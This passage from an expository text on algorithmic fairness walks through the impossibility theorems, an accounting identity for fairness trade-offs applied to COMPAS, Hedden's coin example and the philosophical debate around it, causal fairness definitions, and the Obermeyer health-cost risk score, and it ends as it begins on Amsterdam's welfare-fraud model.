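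- Calibration within groups. The scores are correct probabilities in each group.
- Balance for the negative class. People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class. People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates that work for scores.

The proof needs only simple algebra. Take a group with base rate p. If the score is calibrated, then the scores of all the people in the group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. (Among ten people who score 0.3, for example, the scores add up to 3, and three people have the outcome.) The average score in the group is therefore p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Since a share 1 − p of the group has the first average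 and a share p has the second,

(1 − p)x + py = p.

This equation describes a straight line in x and y. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so a single point has to lie on both groups' lines. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and every point on them satisfies balance. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect because everybody without the outcome scores 0 and everybody with it scores 1.

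The theorem has two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, which also followed from Darlington's algebra in 1971. Neither offers much practical help. When base rates are equal, developers can always satisfy the conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that score doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if people with the same recorded features must get the same score, it is computationally hard to determine whether any more informative score satisfies the conditions.

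In the two-group table, the calibrated scores from earlier are 0.8 for flagged people in both groups, 0.2 for unflagged people in Group A, and 0.05 for unflagged people in Group B. People with the outcome have an average risk score of 0.68 in Group A and 0.65 in Group B, so balance for the positive class nearly holds. People without the outcome have an average risk score of 0.32 in Group A, more than three times the 0.0875 average in Group B.

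The theorem applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a panel of human judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict. The conflict also arises in medical testing. If more women than men carry a certain disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's risk of being a carrier must either be miscalibrated for at least one sex or give men and women different average risk estimates among carriers or among noncarriers.

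### Calibration with one error rate

Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a score could satisfy two of their three conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where the score is calibrated and only one kind of error must be equal across groups. It defines a group's generalized false positive rate as the average score among people without the outcome, and its generalized false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among people with it. In the two-group example, both generalized rates are 0.32 for Group A, while for Group B the false positive rate is 0.0875 and the false negative rate is 0.35.

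In a calibrated score, these costs are tied together by the base rate:

false negative cost = (1 − p)/p × false positive cost.

The ratio is 1 in Group A and 4 in Group B. Improving the score for one group lowers both of its error rates together, and worsening it raises both. Developers can therefore satisfy calibration and one error constraint, but not two. If they match one error rate across the groups, the different ratios prevent the other from matching, unless both rates are zero.

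Suppose we want equal false negative costs. Group B's cost is higher, at 0.35, and we'll assume its scores are already as good as the available information allows. We can then equalize the costs only by making Group A's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues prove that the best way to do this is to pick some people in Group A at random, ignore what is known about them and give them the group's average score. Here, one person in six in Group A would get a score of 0.5. Group A's false negative cost rises from 0.32 to 0.35, but its false positive cost also rises to 0.35, which widens the gap in false positive costs between the two groups.

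The two groups cannot have equal false positive costs here. Group A's is 0.32. If Group B's scores are calibrated, its false positive cost is highest when the scores are least informative, with everyone given the base rate of 0.2, and even then it is only 0.2.

Pleiss and colleagues expected most practitioners to object if their method randomly withheld predictions in a hospital or a court, and they suggested that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than seeking a compromise. I think the method also creates a problem for anyone who defends software by pointing to its calibration, because a developer could discard useful information about one in six members of a single group and the scores would remain perfectly calibrated.

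### An exact account of the trade-off

The theorems so far concern perfect fairness, which nobody expects of software. Knowing how much unfairness must remain and where it can go would be more useful. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) works this out for binary outcomes.

They assume that the score is globally calibrated, which means that a share z of all the people who score z have the outcome, with both groups taken together. This is a weaker condition than calibration within groups. Their identity is

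weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = MSE × (P(A | outcome) − P(A | no outcome)).

On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and what happened (1 or 0). P(A | outcome) is Group A's share of the people with the outcome, and P(A | no outcome) is its share of those without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the total unfairness budget.

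On the left, imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores, calculated separately for people with and without the outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population it concerns times s(1 − s), where s is Group A's share of those people. A difference therefore counts for more if it affects many people and if both groups are well represented among them.

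In the two-group example, scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 give a mean squared error of 0.115. Group A makes up 500 of the 700 people with the outcome and 500 of the 1,300 without it, shares that differ by 0.330. The budget is 0.115 × 0.330 = 0.0379.

| | Difference between groups | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.030 | 0.0714 | 0.0021 |
| Average score, people without the outcome | 0.2325 | 0.1538 | 0.0358 |
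| Miscalibration | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0379 |

Almost the whole budget falls on people without the outcome. The coin-toss remedy of Pleiss and colleagues makes the scores less accurate, raising the mean squared error to 0.1225. It also increases the budget to 0.0404, all of which falls on people without the outcome.

The identity holds for a fairly intuitive reason. People in Group A have the outcome more often than others, and the covariance, which measures this association, is 0.075. A perfect score would be 1.0 higher on average for people with the outcome than for people without it. The actual score is only 0.495 higher (0.671 against 0.177), a shortfall of 0.505. The same fraction of the covariance, 0.505 × 0.075 = 0.0379, must then appear as a link between group and score among people with the same outcome, which is imbalance, or as a link between group and outcome among people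 with the same score, which is miscalibration.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is the special case with no imbalance and no miscalibration. The left side is then zero, so either the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on four standard data sets: the COMPAS data, census income records, German credit records, and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four kinds of model, adding features to make them more accurate, and adjusted the scores to be globally calibrated. The measured total stayed close to the predicted line and shrank as accuracy improved. Because the identity is algebraic, the measurements could deviate from it only through imperfect calibration or rounding the scores into bins, and the results show that neither problem is serious on data sets of this size.

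Their other experiment is more informative, because its result does not follow from algebra alone. They ran methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, and a model of their own with a penalty for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which enlarged the budget. On the COMPAS data, penalizing imbalance among people with a new arrest reversed the direction of the imbalance among people without one.

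Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for this kind of prediction. This holds for the total, but not necessarily for each part. The total is a net figure, so unfairness against Group A in one place can cancel unfairness against Group B in another, and both wrongs could be large even when the budget is nearly zero. More accurate software may also treat some set of people less equally than before. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity does not settle which division of the budget is ethically right.

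### How much the theorems matter in practice

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) showed in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a large set of models can satisfy several fairness criteria at once if we relax the criteria slightly. They conclude that fairness by several measures is much more achievable than researchers had believed.

Chouldechova had already noticed something similar in the COMPAS data. Allowing PPV to differ by even 0.05 between Black and white defendants makes the range of possible error rates quite wide.

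Kleinberg and colleagues did prove an approximate version of their theorem, but it gives little protection against this reply. They show that if the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For an error tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, so the theorem rules out nothing unless the base rates differ by more than 32 percentage points. In ProPublica's data they differ by 12, so the theorem applies to COMPAS only if the tolerance is below about 1.2%. Bell and colleagues are right that a proof of this kind does not show that approximate fairness cannot be achieved.

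The accounting identity is a better test because it gives an exact amount. Elzayn and Goldin's version for flags uses the gaps between the groups in PPV, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. ProPublica's counts give a budget of 0.0263 for COMPAS. Unequal error rates account for 0.0147, and the other 0.0116 is miscalibration, because Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same flag. If Northpointe had removed that miscalibration without making the flags more accurate, the imbalance in error rates would have had to grow.

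The present gaps between Black and white defendants are 4 points in PPV, 6 in the share of unflagged people with a new arrest, and about 20 in each error rate. Suppose Northpointe had kept the overall numbers of correct and mistaken flags and only moved mistakes from one race to the other. By the identity, at least one of the four gaps would still be 8 points or more. Gaps of about 9 points in all four would satisfy the arithmetic, though the actual scores might not allow them. So a developer could in principle cut the disparity that ProPublica found by more than half, but a flag would then mean something noticeably different for the two groups.

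Getting all four gaps below 5 points would take better predictions than COMPAS made. If the software flagged as many people as went on to have a new arrest, its predictions would have to be right about 80% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Slightly relaxing the fairness criteria would therefore not have been enough for COMPAS. The optimistic reply holds where predictions are good or base rates are close, and Elzayn and Goldin note that Bell and colleagues themselves found more room for compromise with better models.

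The theorems are also limited to outcomes with only two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software's only information is whether the number is above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group A makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, and within each half the outcomes are distributed the same way in both groups. People with the same prediction then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold although the groups differ greatly and the predictions are imperfect. The example doesn't apply to rearrest, which has only two values, but researchers who extend the impossibility results to other quantities need to check that the proof still works.

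### What the theorems settled about COMPAS

The theorems show that ProPublica's evidence was not enough to show that COMPAS was biased in the sense many readers probably understood. Northpointe was right that when base rates differ, unequal error rates will appear in any system that has predictive parity and flags some people by mistake, however careful its designers are.

The company was wrong to treat it as settling the dispute. A score can be calibrated even if it treats a group arbitrarily, as the coin-toss example showed, so calibration cannot establish that a score is free of bias. The base rates also did not determine the size of the disparity. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63, and the slightly higher PPV for Black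 defendants contributes 0.85, which reduces the gap. The remaining 1.38 arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of white ones, a difference the identity does not require. If both groups had had the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rates would have been about 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a smaller but still serious gap.

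The theorems also take the target label as given, but arrests are an incomplete record of crime. According to the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so without getting caught. Uneven policing would distort the measured base rates, error rates and calibration. Flores and colleagues wrote that the difference in arrest rates reflects the behaviour of defendants and the criminal justice system, not bias in the test. That is a fair defence of the test, but a judge who uses a score to predict crime still needs to know how much the score reflects policing.

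As with college admissions, the choice between the criteria also depends on what the decision does to people. A mistaken flag harms a defendant who gets a longer sentence because of it. But some American agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there a mistaken flag may even be a benefit. The mathematics doesn't distinguish these uses. It also doesn't settle whether fairness requires equal error rates, which philosophers have since disputed. If fairness doesn't require them, the conflict over COMPAS is much less of a dilemma than it seemed in 2016.

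## Brian Hedden's coin example and the search for one right criterion

The impossibility theorems show that some fairness criteria must be violated when base rates differ, but not which ones, or whether violating them is unfair to anybody. Some writers concluded that every risk score must be unfair to someone. The philosopher Brian Hedden thought it more likely that most of the criteria were wrong. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he examined eleven criteria and argued that ten are not necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair prediction can violate all ten at once.

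Hedden uses "unfair" to mean unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. He is judging the predictions themselves, not what people later do with them.

### Two rooms of coins

Each person in a population gets a random coin and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Someone must predict whether each person's coin will land heads. The obvious rule is to use the number on the label as the person's risk score and to predict heads if it is above 0.5.

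Nothing about this rule seems unfair. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, and no other rule can be expected to predict as well. Hedden then puts 20 people in each room and assumes, for simplicity, that each kind of coin lands heads at exactly its labeled rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
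| Heads predicted, coin lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Heads predicted, coin lands tails | 3 | 4 |
| Tails predicted, coin lands heads | 1 | 4 |
| Tails predicted, coin lands tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1. Average score, people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2. Average score, people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 3. False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4. False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
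| 5. Share of heads predictions that are right | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6. Share of tails predictions that are right | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 7. False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| 8. Share of all predictions that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 9. Share of people with a heads prediction | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10. Heads predictions ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each numbered row shows a quantity that one of the ten criteria requires to be equal in both rooms, and none of them is. In Room A, the rule predicted heads for three of the ten people whose coins land tails, a false positive rate of 3/10. In Room B the rate is 4/10. The first row is the average score of the people whose coins land heads. In Room A, nine of these ten people have a score of 0.75 and one has 0.125, so the average is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.69. In Room B it is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52.

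Only calibration within groups holds. Of the 12 people with a score of 0.75, 9 get heads, and the other three scores are equally accurate.

The base rates are equal here, so the theorems allow all the criteria to hold at once. Elzayn and Goldin's unfairness budget is also zero, but only because the gaps in the first and second rows, 0.17 and −0.17, cancel.

The criteria fail because the rooms hold different mixtures of clear and unclear cases. Most coins in Room A are far from 0.5 and easy to predict, while those in Room B are close to it. The rule treats borderline cases identically in both rooms, but error rates also depend on the mixture. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A simpler version has ten people in each room, with five coins at 0.8 and five at 0.2 in Room A, and five at 0.6 and five at 0.4 in Room B. This version violates the criteria in rows 1 to 6 and row 8.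 The other three fail in Hedden's version because Room A also has more coins above 0.5 than below it.

Nobody can improve the predictions in Room B, so the only way to equalize the rooms' overall accuracy is to make worse predictions in Room A, which seems a poor way to be fair to anyone.

Hedden's case for calibration is more tentative. If calibration failed, the same score would be stronger evidence about a person in one room than in the other, and he thinks this amounts to treating people differently because of their group. But he doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and it can conflict with another popular requirement, that predictions ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know every coin in Room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in Room B has 0.3. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for Room A and 0.3 for Room B, so the predictor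 has to take the room into account. Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement to ignore groups.

### Are people like coins?

Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic. A room has no history of oppression and doesn't affect how anyone's coin lands, whereas race affects both people's circumstances and how others treat them. But he argues that one clear case is enough to refute a claim that some condition is necessary. Researchers also use this method against definitions of goal-directedness. In Hedden's second version, people with some real risk, such as reoffending, receive a perfectly calibrated score and are assigned to the rooms at random. The causes of their risk may be unjust, but the score still doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room.

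Hedden's example counts against the claim that the criteria it violates are necessary for fairness. It is a weaker guide to real disparities, because random assignment produces rooms this different only by chance, and large rooms would be nearly identical. The gaps in Broward County appeared among thousands of defendants, so they need another explanation. Hedden accepts that a violation can be some evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the population.

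Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that Hedden's example covers the wrong kind of prediction. A coin's label can be based on a thousand tosses of that coin alone, but a defendant's risk score has to use data about other people because nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times. They compare Hedden's argument to finding a healthy red whale of one species and concluding that no whale needs to be blue to be healthy, even though whales of another species might need to be.

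They are right about the logic. They add that judging people by data about others may violate a right to be treated as an individual, and that at least one of the rejected criteria may then be needed to make the practice fair. This is less convincing, because if using other people's data is wrong, the court wrongs everyone it scores, and equal error rates between races would not correct that. The scores in Hedden's second version could also come from other people's data, and the rooms would still seem irrelevant.

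The more serious objection concerns injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites several philosophers who deny that artificial groups can show us what fairness requires. David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show it, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could fix this without unreasonably burdening others.

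Changing the coin example shows what this objection adds. Suppose the ten coins labelled 0.6 in Room B are really five with a 0.9 chance of heads and five with a 0.3 chance, because the labellers tested Room A's coins one by one but Room B's only as a batch. Six of the ten still land heads on average, so the scores remain calibrated. Yet five people now get a prediction of heads when testing each coin would have given them a prediction of tails. Room B's high error rate is a clue to this problem, which a calibration check would not detect.

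Hedden could answer that the labelling was unfair but the prediction was not. That would save his thesis, but developers choose the data as well as the rule, and a defendant has little reason to care which of the two caused the unfairness. Hedden thinks developers should sometimes change or abandon a fair algorithm because using it causes harm. He would usually rather address the harm by other means, much as a city can charge drivers for congestion and cut poorer people's taxes instead of exempting them.

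### Error ratios and base rates

A year before Hedden's article, the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration and predictive parity are the wrong measures of fairness. Her argument starts from the difference between belief and action. After a bat got into a house, a doctor thought it unlikely that the baby there had been bitten, but recommended rabies shots anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial but to hold him liable in a civil one. In both cases, the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence. Equal predictive accuracy bears on what people should believe about a score, and Hellman thinks that fairness mostly concerns what they do.

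She therefore looks at how a system balances the two kinds of error. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that applied this ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would treat the two groups unequally, just as if it convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence. Hellman's measure, error ratio parity, requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same for each group. By ProPublica's counts, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

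The coin example shows why this can mislead. The ratio is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B, although the predictor used the same cut-off in both. Hellman had already pointed out that if police arrest the first hundred people they meet, a court should release far more of them than if police arrest only strong suspects, even if it weighs the evidence the same way. She concludes that unequal ratios only suggest unfairness. They give a court reason to check whether the data are accurate and whether past injustice produced the difference in base rates.

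Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their main claims suggest, since both treat unequal errors as evidence of unfairness and not as unfairness in itself. They still disagree about whether fairness is mainly about predictions or decisions.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva looks instead at groups' average scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires differences between these averages to reflect differences in the groups' base rates. It is designed to catch a fault permitted by a weak form of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, even if the score doesn't match that frequency. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of people who score 0.9 have the outcome, as do 20% of people who score 0.1. If 90% of Group A and 10% of Group B score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.1, the average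 scores are 0.82 and 0.18, a difference of 0.64. The base rates are 0.29 and 0.21, a difference of only 0.08.

The coin example satisfies Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. But Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the criterion, though strictly weaker than calibration, still conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases. For scores, the conflict follows from the algebra behind Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in two groups with different base rates p and q. The groups' average scores then differ by (p − q)(y − x). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p − q, so y − x must be 1, which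 means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Base rate tracking also faces the moral objection that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. Airports screen everybody's bags, and many people would find it less fair to screen only the passengers who seemed riskier.

### Whether philosophers have agreed

Even calibration, the criterion Hedden's example left standing, has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone, because a score that is calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS scores, for example, meant roughly the same for Black and white defendants but not for men and women. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair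 in some cases but not in others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, denies that fairness requires calibration, because we don't usually think a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfair.

Other recent work does not choose between the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence that decision-makers don't. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed Spanning, a weaker version of calibration that can hold together with equal error rates. This avoids the theorem, but a criterion that is compatible with its rivals still needs a moral argument.

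The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the literature "has a hole at its very center" because writers rarely explain what they think fairness is. That seems right about much of the disagreement. Hedden's example relies on the judgment that the prediction is obviously fair, and people who think fairness depends on history will not accept that this judgment carries over to race. Still, the example makes it difficult to maintain that a gap in error rates is unfair regardless of its cause.

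### Judging definitions by their consequences

Formal work can also count against a definition by showing what would happen if an institution adopted it. The clearest example concerns fairness definitions that use a causal model, a graph of variables and their causal links used to work out the effects of changing a variable. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sorted these definitions into two families and applied them to an imaginary college.

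In their notation, A is an applicant's race, X is what the college knows about the applicant (race and test score), and D is the decision, with D = 1 for admission. Y(1) is whether the applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) is whether the applicant would graduate from another college if rejected. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the condition after the vertical bar specifies which people to compare.

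| Definition | Condition | Meaning for the college |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Y(1) ⊥ A given D = 0 | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated if admitted |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | D ⊥ A given Y(1) | Applicants who would graduate if admitted have the same chance of admission whatever their race, and so do those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | D ⊥ A given Y(0), Y(1) and W | As above, but comparing applicants who also share Y(0) and certain chosen features W |
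| Counterfactual fairness | E[D(a′) given X] = E[D given X] | Changing applicants' race to a′, with all its effects, would not change their chance of admission |
| Path-specific fairness | As above, for chosen causal paths | Race may affect admission in some ways but not in others |

The first three definitions limit how decisions affect disparities between groups, and the last two limit how race affects decisions. For example, a college might accept that race affects admission by affecting applicants' preparation, but not by affecting their access to test coaching.

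Nilforoshan and colleagues suppose that people judge the college by how many admitted students graduate and how many come from an underrepresented group. The value of admitting an applicant is the chance that the applicant graduates, plus a bonus λ for members of that group. Stakeholders can disagree about λ, as long as it isn't negative. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy. Every stakeholder would prefer that alternative, whatever their λ. Economists call the worse policy strongly Pareto dominated.

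The paper then proves that this is almost always true for every definition in the table except counterfactual predictive parity. The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalized odds. An undominated policy has to set a cut-off for each group and admit the most promising applicants within it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. But the definition requires the groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. The college can choose cut-offs that meet one of these requirements, but they will meet the other only by coincidence.

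"Almost always" allows for such coincidences. Suppose there are only three types of applicant. Each population is then a set of three shares that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. The exceptional populations form a curve across the triangle. The curve has no area, so a point picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of landing on it. The proof extends this idea to infinitely many types.

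One exceptional population is a society where the two groups are exactly alike, because a single cut-off would then satisfy the definition with no loss. Real groups are never exactly alike, but they might be close. The theorem doesn't quantify how much worse the dominated policy is, so the loss in such a society could be negligible.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Stakeholders agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all and about how to rank applicants of the same race. If some stakeholders ranked them by hardship and others by their chance of graduating, the theorem would not apply.
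- All the value comes from who gets in. Someone who thinks it matters in itself that race has no effect on a decision is not among the stakeholders, although this is probably why many people find counterfactual fairness attractive.
- No large block of applicants has exactly the same value to the college. Without this condition, many more policies can escape domination.
- An alternative counts as available if it fits the number of places. The law may forbid it, as Congress forbade American employers to adjust test scores by race in 1991.

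Counterfactual predictive parity is an exception because it imposes only one constraint. But Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that it still leads to dominated policies in a common case, where the underrepresented group has a lower average chance of graduating and each group's chances follow a bell-like curve from a certain family.

In the college example, path-specific fairness forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of race or test score. Some applicant has the best chance of admission, and the definition requires that chance to equal the average chance of the people the applicant might have been with a different race. An average can equal the maximum only if everybody in it has the maximum, so all of those people must have the same chance. Repeating the argument extends that chance to every other applicant. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and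 race did not affect age, it could choose by age but still not by test score.

This argument depends on race affecting scores unpredictably, so that any applicant might have had any score. If changing race always moved a score by the same number of points, the college could set cut-offs for different races that many points apart. But nobody who proposed the definition was asking for a lottery, so the result still shows that the formula failed to capture what they wanted.

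Liang and Lu (2024) reached a related conclusion in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* by comparing equal error rates with the rule someone would choose without knowing which group they would belong to. Suppose 90% of one group needs a treatment, 10% of an equally large group needs it, and a hospital can see only which group a patient belongs to. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is right for 90% of patients in each. Equal error rates would require treating both groups at the same rate, which is right for only half of all patients, whatever the rate. Even someone who cares deeply about equality between the groups would choose the first policy. The two approaches agree for some populations, but Liang and Lu prove that no rule of one kind matches a rule of the other for every population.

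These results count against using the definitions as constraints on decisions, but people can still use them to look for problems, as Hellman does with error ratios. The results also don't give the college a neutral alternative, because someone still has to choose λ, which is the same quantity as the k that Darlington asked colleges to state openly in 1971.

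## A health-care risk score and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Most fairness criteria compare a system's predictions with a recorded outcome. A system can meet them and still be unfair if the record measures the wrong thing, as happened with a score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It can also meet them on old cases and fail on new ones, as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model did, although officials had tried hard to make it fair.

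### A score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs extra primary-care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. Vendors normally keep their data secret, but the researchers had the scores, the data used to calculate them and the patients' later medical records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program,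 and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues knew that a score cannot generally meet every fairness criterion, so they chose one that suited the purpose of the program:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white),

where R is the risk score and Y is what later happened to the patient. Apart from the setting, this is the criterion that Cleary applied to college admissions tests in 1966. They checked it for two outcomes. When Y was the cost of a patient's care, which is what the software predicts, the score was calibrated for both races. When Y was illness, it was not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

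Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that unequal access to care leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are.

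A simplified calculation shows that calibration for cost made the gap in illness unavoidable. Suppose care costs k dollars per chronic condition, and k is lower for Black patients. If a score of r means an expected cost of r dollars for everybody, patients with that score have r/k conditions on average, which is more for the group with the lower k. The observed averages of 4.8 and 3.8 would follow if the hospital spent 21% less per condition on Black patients. The 21% is a rough figure because real costs depend on which conditions a patient has. But no score can be calibrated for both cost and illness if the two groups' illnesses cost different amounts.

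The study's best-known figure is that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, not from training the software on a different target label. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The 46.5% is far above Black patients' share of the sample, which was about 12%.

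The researchers also trained new models. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that replacing the insurance claims with biological data about the patients cut the number of Black patients' chronic conditions that the score failed to account for from nearly 50,000 to fewer than 8,000, a reduction of 84%. This is better evidence of what a developer could achieve than the simulation, which sorted patients by their actual health, something software has to predict.

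Cost was a convenient label that predicted health well by some measures, and nothing suggests that the vendor chose it to make its score look fair.

### Why other criteria would have missed it

A different fairness criterion would not have helped if the hospital had still applied it to cost. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and everyone with high costs is seriously ill. In Group A, nobody else is seriously ill. In Group B, another 100 people are seriously ill but cannot get treatment, so their costs are low and the software, which predicts costs, does not enrol them.

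| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 200 | 200 |
| With high costs | 200 | 200 |
| Enrolled, with high costs | 160 | 160 |
| Share of enrolled people with high costs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate for cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False negative rate for cost | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seriously ill | 200 | 300 |
| Enrolled, seriously ill | 160 | 160 |
| False negative rate for illness | 0.20 | 0.47 |

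The software meets predictive parity and error-rate balance exactly. The impossibility theorems don't apply, because the base rates for cost are equal. Yet a seriously ill person in Group B is more than twice as likely as one in Group A to be left out.

All these criteria use only the prediction, the group and the recorded outcome, and nobody can work out from those that 100 people in Group B are ill. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, doesn't use the outcome, so a bad target label cannot distort it. But this example satisfies it too, because the criterion doesn't depend on how many people in each group need care.

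Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus made a similar point about equality of opportunity in a 2020 article, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A bank might lend to equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay, but if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay. Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models that include such influences, for example the effect of access to care on health costs. A developer using such a model would have to state the assumption that went wrong in the hospital. But they admit that many causal models can fit the same data, so the developer needs outside knowledge to choose between them.

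In the hospital, that knowledge came from diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which showed how sick people were independently of what their care had cost. Critics of COMPAS had no comparable record of crimes the police never discovered, and researchers who need labelled examples of deception have a similar problem.

Even illness is an imperfect label, because doctors can only diagnose people who come to see them. A count of diagnosed conditions may therefore understate illness among people with poor access to care. The hospital also wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. If that assumption is wrong, a score calibrated for illness could still select the wrong people.

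### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check system in 2019, the year a national scandal emerged over child-care benefits. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more of the incorrect applications, and avoid bias.

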